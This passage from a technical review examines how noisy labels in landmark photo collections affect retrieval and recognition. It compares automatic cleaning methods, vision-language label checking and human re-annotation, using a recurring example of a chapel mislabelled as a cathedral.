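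The 2021 competition team from Alibaba put the deleted photos back because they might contain useful information about a building's interior or exterior. The team trained its networks first on the cleaned photos, then added the deleted photos of landmarks that remained after cleaning, and finally used the whole collection. It changed the weights in smaller steps at each stage, so the noisier photos had less influence. The entry came second with a retrieval score of 53.0, which shows that a strong system can use the deleted photos. However, the team gives no score for the same system trained only on cleaned photos, so the result doesn't show whether the deleted photos helped.

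When the team gave every landmark equal weight in training, the retrieval score of a smaller network fell from 30.6 to 27.3. This suggests that photos of rare landmarks are noisy and that giving them more weight hurt the training.

### Training on full and cleaned collections

Two collections allow a direct comparison of training with and without cleaning. The older one, Landmarks, came from search-engine queries. Cleaning left 25% of its photos and 87% of its landmarks, according to *Learning with Label Noise for Image Retrieval by Selecting Interactions* (Ibrahimi, Sors and colleagues, 2021). Weyand and colleagues trained the same type of network on the original and cleaned versions, and Yokoo and colleagues did the same for Google Landmarks Dataset v2.

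The tests include Revisited Oxford and Revisited Paris, two standard sets with 70 query photos each, sorted by difficulty. All scores run from 0 to 100. The retrieval scores are higher when a system ranks photos of the right landmark near the top. The naming score is µAP.

| Training collection | Test | Full | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | Revisited Oxford, medium | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Landmarks | Revisited Oxford, hard | 24.3 | 28.3 |
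| Landmarks | Revisited Paris, medium | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| Landmarks | Revisited Paris, hard | 47.1 | 46.0 |
| Landmarks | Google's test photos, retrieval | 13.27 | 13.55 |
| Landmarks | Google's test photos, naming | 23.20 | 22.23 |
| Google Landmarks v2 | Revisited Oxford, hard | 54.81 | 58.94 |
| Google Landmarks v2 | Revisited Paris, hard | 74.40 | 78.13 |
| Google Landmarks v2 | Google's test photos, retrieval | 27.81 | 28.83 |

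Cleaning usually improved retrieval, by up to about four points, with far fewer training photos. It probably had almost no effect on naming, since the naming score fell by one point on the test photos and rose from 20.07 to 20.48 on a separate validation set. Neither paper reports how much scores vary between training runs or compares naming after training on the full and cleaned versions of Google's collection.

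The comparison by Yokoo and colleagues also helps explain why the team's retrieval score had jumped when it added the cleaned collection. A network trained only on the older Google collection scored 20.7 on Google's test photos. Training on the new collection without cleaning raised the score to 27.8, and cleaning raised it to 28.8. Most of the gain therefore came from the new photos and landmarks.

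The Oxford and Paris tests cover only 11 landmarks each, so removing obscure landmarks barely affects their scores. When Weyand and colleagues removed another 53,557 landmarks from the cleaned collection, all with fewer than 15 photos, none of these scores fell by more than 1.2 points. This result is reassuring for someone searching for a famous Oxford college, but it is little evidence of how well search works for a chapel with five photos.

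### Letting similar photos vote

Neighbour voting keeps all the photos and estimates how well each tag fits. Li, Snoek and Worring, in *Learning Tag Relevance by Neighbor Voting for Social Image Retrieval* (2008), score a tag w on a photo I as

n(I, w) = number of the k most similar photos that also have tag w

The software ignores neighbours by the same photographer, so photos in one person's album can't confirm each other's tags. It scores only the tags a photo already has, and search results then show photos with higher scores first.

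Li and colleagues show that, on average, a photo that really shows w gets more votes than one that doesn't. The expected difference is

E(ε) × [P(w | shown) − P(w | not shown)]

where ε is the number of extra neighbours that show w when the photo itself does. The difference is positive if similar photos tend to show the same thing, and if people use the tag more often when the thing is in the picture.

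One test of neighbour voting used one million Flickr photos and ten search words, such as "bridge" and "tiger", with 1,000 hand-checked photos for each word. With votes from 1,000 neighbours, the mean average precision rose from 0.54 to 0.67. The top ten results were at least as good as before for nine of the ten words. They were slightly worse for "tiger", and none of its top five results was relevant, partly because photos of toy tigers and places named after tigers moved up.

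Neighbour voting cannot detect a wrong name that is more common among the neighbours than the right one. If a photo of the chapel is tagged with both names and its neighbours are the other chapel photos, "cathedral" gets about 45 votes and "chapel" about 20. The formula's P(w | not shown) is an average over every photo without the cathedral, so it can be tiny even though the rate among chapel photos is 0.45. The method can still help someone who types "cathedral", because photos of the cathedral will probably get more votes for that name and rank above those of the chapel. But it doesn't help someone who uploads a photo of the chapel to find out its name.

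A stricter method trusts a tag only if two photographers used it on very similar photos. Kennedy, Slaney and Weinberger (2009), in *Reliable Tags Using Image Similarity*, searched 19.6 million Flickr photos for such pairs. Only about 7% of the photos they checked had a match, but precision in the top ten results rose by 37% in relative terms. Many of the remaining errors for "airplane" and "boat" were photos taken from an airplane or a boat. The method would also accept a wrong landmark name if two visitors took similar photos of the skyline from Coit Tower and tagged them "Coit Tower".

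### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each label with the predictions of a network that hasn't seen it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, divide the photos into four parts, train on three, predict names for the fourth, and repeat until every photo has a prediction. They then compute a threshold for each name j:

t(j) = average of p(j) over all photos labelled j

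Here p(j) is the probability that the network gives to name j. If a photo has a different label but its p(j) is at least the threshold t(j), the software counts it as a probable photo of j. If several names pass their thresholds, the software picks the most probable one.

The separate thresholds let the software catch mislabelled photos of the chapel. A network that has learned the label frequencies gives "cathedral" a probability of 1 for photos of the cathedral and 0.69 for photos of the chapel. The thresholds are therefore 0.99 for "cathedral" and 0.31 for "chapel". For a chapel photo labelled "cathedral", the probability of "cathedral" is below its threshold, but the 0.31 for "chapel" just meets the second. The software therefore correctly flags the photo, even though the network gives "cathedral" the higher probability.

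A simpler rule would flag every photo whose label differs from the network's top answer. The table compares the two rules, first with the same error rate for every chapel photo, and then with the earlier example, in which visitors made most of their errors on photos taken from the square.

| Pattern of errors | Rule | Wrong labels found, out of 45 | Correct "chapel" labels flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
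| Same for every photo | Top answer | 0 | 20 |
| Same for every photo | Confident learning | 45 | 0 |
| Mostly from the square | Top answer | 8 | 3 |
| Mostly from the square | Confident learning | 8 | 0 |

In the first case, the simpler rule flags every correct label and no wrong ones. Confident learning can detect a majority error as long as people use "chapel" more often for the chapel than for any other building, even if "chapel" isn't the most common name for the chapel. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under this condition, their method finds exactly the wrong labels if the network's probabilities are accurate enough.

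However, the result of 45 out of 45 is fragile because the chapel photos only just meet the threshold. The proof fails if errors vary from photo to photo. If the network's probabilities scatter evenly around 0.31, the cleaning will miss about half of the 45 wrong labels.

The second pattern is a bigger problem. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the building, but here it also depends on the view. The network gives "chapel" a probability of 0.68 for the front door and 0.08 for the view from the square, and the threshold rises to 0.59. The method misses all 37 wrong labels on views from the square.

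Northcutt and colleagues report that confident learning outperformed seven other methods on CIFAR-10 and moderately improved accuracy on ImageNet. The method estimated that 645 of ImageNet's missile pictures had the broader label "projectile", a mistake much like tagging a building with the name of its city. Google's landmark collection would be far harder to clean, because the method uses a probability for each pairing of photo and name, about 840 billion in all, and many landmarks have too few photos for a network to learn them from three quarters of the data.

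### Choosing which pairs to learn from

Instead of deleting photos, a retrieval system can ignore suspicious pairs of them during training. Networks that produce embeddings often learn from pairs, with software pulling together the embeddings of photos with the same label and pushing others apart. For two photos with embeddings a distance D apart, Ibrahimi and colleagues use the loss

D if the labels are the same, and max(0, m − D) if they differ

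where m is the distance beyond which the software stops pushing. One wrong label can affect many pairs. The 45 chapel photos labelled "cathedral" form 45,000 pairs with the 1,000 photos of the cathedral, and training on those pairs pulls the two buildings together.

Their method, T-SINT, uses a second network called a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the main network's weights. If the teacher places two photos with the same label too far apart, the software leaves that pair out of the loss. The cutoff depends on the share of pairs to keep, which Ibrahimi and colleagues first estimate as

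[(1 − r)² × (k² − k) + k] / k²

where r is the share of wrong labels and k is the number of photos per label in a batch. With half the labels wrong and four photos per label, the software would keep about 44% of the pairs, including each photo's pair with itself.

After training on the uncleaned Landmarks collection, T-SINT scored 57.2 on the hard Revisited Paris test, compared with 51.3 for ordinary training on pairs. A method that discards whole photos scored 49.5, and one that gives less weight to difficult pairs scored 56.1. Ignoring suspicious pairs or giving them less weight therefore seems to work better here than discarding photos, though T-SINT has little advantage over the simpler weighting method. T-SINT also needs a good teacher network. On a noisy collection of car photos, a version with a weaker one scored 38.1%, below the 44.9% for ordinary training.

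Pair selection cannot detect that most photos of the chapel have the wrong name, but it can reduce the harm this does to training. A good teacher would leave out most of the 45,000 mixed pairs and keep pairs of chapel photos, which belong together even though both have the wrong label. The estimate of how many pairs to keep assumes that two mislabelled photos rarely get the same wrong name, so it would need adjusting for neighbouring landmarks.

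### Bringing in outside evidence

All these methods take their evidence about names from the labels they are supposed to clean. Vision-language models can add knowledge from other sources, and recent work uses them to check labels as well as captions. *Web-Scale Visual Entity Recognition* (Caron, Fathi and colleagues, 2024) found that a model produced better labels when it was given candidate names with context, such as Wikipedia text, and asked to reason about them than when it labelled pictures directly. Training on the resulting data improved scores on a test of naming things in pictures by 6.9%. This could work for the chapel if both names were among the candidates and Wikipedia described the difference.

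*AutoVDC* (2025) gives a clearer measure of how well a model checks labels, though on photos of traffic. Software first proposed possible annotation errors, finding 86% of the real ones, but only 19% of its proposals were correct. A version of Llama with 11 billion parameters then checked them:

| Checker | Real errors it confirmed | Confirmed errors that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without extra training | 51% | 30% |
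| Llama trained for the task | 89% | 78% |

With the trained model, the two stages together would find about 77% of the errors (0.86 × 0.89). The untrained model is small and old by current standards, so newer ones may do better. Telling two churches apart is also a different task from checking whether a box in a traffic photo contains a car.

Some checks test whether a group of photos belongs together before identifying what they show. *Beyond Semantic Search* (2026) gives a model several photos with a landmark's label and has it decide whether they show one physical thing or only share a theme, such as different buildings on a campus. The model has to name the landmark only if the photos show one thing. Forty-five photos of the chapel would pass the first step whatever their label, so catching a wrong label would depend on whether the model knew the chapel's name.

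A model can also add new errors. In one failure examined for *Too Late to Recall*, a model identified the Grand Palace Hotel as "European Union", apparently because the building had an EU flag. If relabelling software used that answer, it would replace a missing or doubtful name with a plainly wrong one.

GPS coordinates are another source of outside evidence, but labels based on them can be noisy too. *FlexGlue* (2026) examines software that judges whether two similar-looking photos show the same part of a scene. Training an existing model on a collection with GPS-based labels lowered its score on a more accurately labelled test from 78.6% to 73.3%. The GPS labels often marked overlapping photos as showing different things. A filter that relied on such labels could separate two photos of the same chapel because one was taken from across the square.

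## How much human correction helps

People can correct the labels used to train a system or the labels used to test it. Correcting training labels, or the names stored in an index, can change the name a user sees. Correcting test labels changes only how the system's answers are scored. If someone corrects the test label on a photo of the chapel from "cathedral" to "chapel", a system that answers "cathedral" loses a point but still gives the same answer. Researchers call both kinds of correction re-annotation, and the most dramatic result for landmarks comes from correcting test labels.

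### A score that nearly doubled

When Weyand and colleagues reviewed systems' answers to their test photos, they found that many apparent errors came from missing test labels. Some photos showed two landmarks but had only one name. Others fit either of two names, such as a mountain and the park around it. Some photos that were supposed to contain no landmark did contain one.

Raters could not realistically pick from 200,000 names, so Weyand and colleagues took candidate names from the ten best entries in a public competition. Raters saw sample photos stored under a landmark's name beside test photos for which an entry had proposed that name, and clicked on the test photos that showed the landmark. Three raters judged each of about 10,000 photos for the naming test and 90,000 for the retrieval test, and the majority decided. The work took about 800 hours, or roughly ten seconds per judgment.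 It increased the number of labels by 72% for naming and 30% for retrieval.

The table gives µAP for the top three teams in the naming competition, whose systems did not change.

| Team | Before re-annotation | After re-annotation |
|---|---|---|
| smlyaka | 35.54 | 69.39 |
| JL | 37.61 | 66.53 |
| GLRunner | 35.99 | 53.08 |

The team that started with the lowest of the three scores ended up with the highest. The scores rose so much partly because confident errors lower µAP more than hesitant ones. In the earlier example, a system named two landmarks correctly but scored only 58, because its most confident answer gave a landmark's name to a photo of a dog. Suppose that photo showed the landmark instead, but the test labels missed it. The system would still score 58 until someone added the label, and then it would score 100.

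Human correction barely changed the retrieval scores. For example, smlyaka's went from 37.25 to 37.19. The retrieval test counts every photo stored under a landmark's name as a correct result, whatever the photo shows. Each added name made more of the retrieved photos correct, but it also added correct results that the systems had failed to retrieve, so the two effects almost cancelled out.

Raters could add a name only if one of the ten entries had proposed it with high confidence. If all ten mistook a chapel for the cathedral, the raters never saw the chapel's name. The new labels may be unfair to later systems that recognize landmarks these ten missed. The sample photos also came from the uncorrected collection, so a rater who didn't know the landmark had to trust that most of those photos showed it.

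### Errors in other tests

Missing labels were also the main problem in the standard Oxford and Paris tests. For *Revisiting Oxford and Paris* (2018), Radenović, Iscen and colleagues had five annotators search both collections for photos that might show each landmark. The annotators rated each candidate as an easy match, a hard match, unclear or not a match, and each was labelled by majority vote. Relabelling turned 236 non-matches into matches and only 7 of the 2,589 original matches into non-matches, counting a photo once for each group of similar queries.

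Another 1,176 photos that the old test ignored because they showed less than a quarter of the landmark became matches. Radenović and colleagues explain that people now expect more of image search than they did ten years earlier, so part of this re-annotation changed what counts as a match instead of correcting mistakes. Annotators could label a photo a hard match only if they recognized the landmark without its surroundings. This rule would help with the chapel, because a photo identifiable only by the square would be labelled unclear.

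When test labels are wrong, a system can score higher by repeating a common mistake. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. On ImageNet, the confident learning algorithm flagged 5,440 of 50,000 photos as possibly mislabelled, and crowd workers confirmed a problem with 2,916 of those flagged.

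Removing these errors left the overall ranking of 34 networks largely unchanged. But on the photos for which workers agreed on a different label, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. One explanation is that larger networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely. The choice of photos may have exaggerated the effect, because the software flagged them using the predictions of another network, ResNet-50, and this method probably favours networks that behave like ResNet-50.

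The same thing could happen with the chapel. If tourists supplied both the training and test labels, a system that had learned to answer "cathedral" would outscore one that correctly answered "chapel".

Correcting a benchmark's labels can also change how vision-language models rank. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects the labels of POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object is in a photo. Some models with the best original scores, including InternVL2.5-8B, fell to the bottom of the ranking. A correction can therefore affect users indirectly if a company uses the scores to choose its system.

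### Hand-checked training photos

Kennedy and colleagues used the New York photos from the count of correct tags to test directly how much human labels help in recognizing landmarks. For each of the 15 places, they trained three recognizers: one on Flickr photos that people had checked, one on Yahoo image search results for the place's name, and one on Flickr photos with unchecked tags. They then measured how well each recognizer ranked photos of the place above other photos.

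The mean average precision was 0.198 with human labels and 0.121 with web search, but the difference varied greatly from place to place. This is their rough grouping, which leaves out the Flatiron Building:

| Places | Web search | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Statue of Liberty, Times Square | Good | Good |
| Brooklyn Bridge, Chrysler Building, Empire State Building, Grand Central, Guggenheim | Fair | Good |
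| George Washington Bridge, World Trade Center | Poor | Good |
| Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, Columbia University, Metropolitan Museum of Art, Queensboro Bridge, Verrazano-Narrows Bridge | Poor | Poor |

Human labels helped most when web photos looked different from the photos people took themselves. They helped little when a place looked much the same in both kinds of photo, or when photos of it were too varied for either recognizer to learn. For the Statue of Liberty and Columbia University, web search did slightly better, apparently because it supplied many more photos of similar quality.

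Most of the gain over web search probably came from the hand-checking. The hand-checked photos also had the advantage of coming from Flickr, like the test photos. But recognizers trained on unchecked Flickr tags had the same advantage and did only about as well as those trained on web search.

Checking took two or three hours per place. Kennedy and colleagues also trained software to predict which places would benefit most. Labelling only the four places the software recommended saved almost 75% of the work and achieved about three quarters of the gain from labelling all 15. Mean average precision was 10% lower in relative terms than with all 15 labelled.

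This was a best case, because Kennedy and colleagues chose the software's inputs using the known results for the same 15 places. The most useful input measured how closely the web photos resembled users' photos, while the number of available photos was a poor guide. The recognizers used only simple measures of colour, texture and edges, so their absolute scores are weak evidence about modern networks.

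*CleanNet* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) reports a comparison of modern networks trained on photos of clothes. A network trained on a million web photos, about 62% of them correctly labelled, was 68.94% accurate, while one trained on 50,000 hand-labelled photos reached 75.19%. Using both sets, and human checks to give doubtful web photos less weight, raised accuracy to 79.90%. But there were only 14 types of clothing, so each had thousands of hand-labelled photos, far more than most landmarks have in total.

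### Making a few checks go further

Checking all 4.13 million photos in Weyand and colleagues' training collection would take about 33,000 hours at the rate of the test re-annotation, with three raters per photo. Researchers have therefore tried to use a small number of human checks to learn how to correct the remaining labels.

Veit, Alldrin and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision*, used checks on about 40,000 photos to clean the labels of nine million. Another image classifier had produced the original labels, and raters judged 26.6% of those they checked to be false. A small network learned to predict the raters' corrections from the photo and its existing labels:

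cleaned labels = existing labels + predicted correction

The software keeps each result between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The main recognizer then trains on the cleaned labels, plus the human labels where they exist. The table gives average precision, first with all labels pooled and then averaged over the 6,012 classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Training | All labels pooled | Average over classes |
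|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 83.82 | 61.82 |
| Original labels, then only the checked photos | 85.88 | 61.53 |
| Cleaned labels and checked photos | 87.67 | 62.38 |

Training further on the checked photos alone made the average over classes slightly worse, because most classes had too few of them. Cleaning the labels improved both measures, but it added only 0.56 points to the average over classes, which is the more relevant measure for landmarks because most of them are rare.

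The chapel would be a difficult case for this method. It helped most with classes in which 20% to 80% of the labels were false, but only about 4% of the photos labelled "cathedral" show the chapel. Veit and colleagues used checks on about 0.4% of their photos. At that rate, raters would have about a one in four chance of seeing any of the chapel's 65 labelled photos.

CleanNet uses checks on some classes to find errors in others. Raters answer only whether a photo's label is right. From their answers, a network learns to recognize typical photos of a class, even a class that nobody has checked, and combines them into one embedding. In training, each photo then gets the weight

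weight = max(0, cosine similarity of the photo's embedding and its label's embedding)

A photo of the chapel labelled "cathedral" should get a low weight if the buildings look different enough. On web photos of 101 dishes, accuracy rose from 81.44% to 83.95% when raters had checked examples of every dish, and by 1.75 points, about 70% of the full gain, when they had checked only 31 dishes. A collection of 203,000 landmarks needs this kind of transfer from checked to unchecked categories, although dishes may be easier to tell apart than neighbouring churches.

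Lee and colleagues' best-known figure is weaker evidence about human checking, because it comes from an experiment in which a pretrained network checked the images instead of people. On WebVision, a collection of 2.4 million web photos, checking 3.2% of the images gave 47% of the gain from checking them all.

### Changing 13 tags

In the chapel example, 45 of the 65 place tags are "cathedral" and 20 are "chapel". If someone changes 13 of the wrong tags to "chapel", then "chapel" leads 33 to 32, and software that names a cluster by its most common tag gets the name right. Raters who can only answer yes or no can remove a wrong tag but can't replace it, so they would need to remove 26 to leave "chapel" ahead 20 to 19.

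A random audit is very unlikely to make either change. In a collection of 20,000 photos, a 1% audit covers 200 photos and includes, on average, 0.65 of the chapel's 65 photos with place tags. To find 13 of the wrong tags at random, raters would have to check about 29% of the collection, or 5,800 photos. If they checked only the chapel's tagged photos, they would need to look at about 19.

One more correct tag than wrong tags is enough for software that picks the most common tag, but not for every system. If a trained network reproduces the mix of labels in its training data, as in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, it would still call about half of new chapel photos "cathedral". Correcting all 45 tags would be much safer.

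Software can help choose which photos to check. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the answers of 66 networks with ImageNet labels that people had since rechecked. The photos that every network got wrong were often mislabelled, not just difficult. The last column below is calculated from Guo's other figures by multiplying the share of photos checked by their error rate, then dividing by the overall error rate of 11.1%.

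| Photos checked | Share of the collection | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 3.8% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| All 66 networks disagree with the label | 3.8% | 61% | About 21% |
| One network disagrees with the label | About 25% | 28% | About 63% |

Targeting can help even more when people know which landmark they are looking for. Radenović and colleagues wanted a large set of photos showing none of their 22 landmarks. They ranked 4.1 million photos from other regions by similarity to the landmarks and inspected the top 2,000 for each. They found 110 photos that did show one of the landmarks, some of which were in the set because of faulty coordinates. That is one in every 400 inspected, compared with about one in 37,000 for random checking if those 110 were the only ones.

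Targeted checks still miss many errors. In a separate review by Northcutt and colleagues, experts found a wrong label with a clear replacement on 17.7% of flagged ImageNet photos and 3.2% of unflagged ones. At those rates, about 60% of these errors would be among the unflagged photos, because there were many more of them.

This approach would probably miss the chapel's wrong labels, because the predictions of a network trained on them would conflict only with the correct ones. Looking for clusters in which many photos of the same building have different names would be better, because a rater who knows the building could then correct a whole cluster with one decision.

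*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) describes random selection as one of the most straightforward ways to choose training labels for rechecking. The paper assumes that every wrong name is equally likely, so its error model doesn't cover a landmark that keeps getting the name of a famous neighbour.

### When raters make the same mistake

Asking several people helps only if they make different mistakes. If three raters each independently have a 10% chance of calling the chapel the cathedral, the majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. But if each is as likely to be wrong as the tourists were (69%), the majority will be wrong about 77% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

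A suggested answer can lead raters to make the same mistake. In the ImageNet review, crowd workers spent an average of five seconds on a photo and experts spent 67. The workers more often accepted the software's proposed correction when the experts thought neither label fitted. Similarly, a rater offered only "cathedral" and "town hall" for the chapel may choose one of them. Experts can be wrong too, and at first they agreed on only 77% of the photos.

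Disagreement remains even after more careful relabelling. ImageNet's validation photos have two independent sets of human corrections, and Guo found that for 86% of the photos, the two sets agree on whether the original label is right. The first set rejects 11.1% of the labels and the second rejects 15.7%. These figures imply that the second set rejects only a little over half of the labels rejected by the first. Some of the difference comes from how each team defined an error.

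Volkov, Kisel and colleagues made one of those sets by training seven annotators, keeping in constant contact with them and repeatedly revising the instructions as new problems came up (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). In an earlier case study of difficult photos on which GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time and were right in the other half. This supports using a model to point out possible errors, but gives little support for letting it change labels on its own.

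Volkov and colleagues also warn that their annotators were all from European backgrounds and weren't wildlife experts, so they may have misunderstood some objects and species. Landmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a rater who recognises a cathedral may not know the chapel beside it. Comparing photos doesn't establish a building's name, and raters can disagree about which photos match. For *Visual Landmark Recognition from Internet Photo Collections*, three people rated each of about 26,800 pairings of test photos and photo clusters as good, ok or bad matches. In 1,800 cases, all three gave different answers.

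Users of a product could supply the missing local knowledge, as in the Google patent that lets people correct a cluster's name. But a tourist who thinks the chapel is the cathedral could confirm the wrong name. At a famous site, visitors using the product probably outnumber residents using it, so counting every response equally could preserve the original error.

Looking up a photo's source can help a rater who doesn't know the place. Volkov and colleagues changed one ImageNet label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a nearly identical American snake, after a reverse image search traced the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A similar search could mislead someone checking the chapel, because it might turn up the tourists' pages that call it the cathedral. A sign in the photo or the chapel's own website would be better evidence than another copy of the caption.
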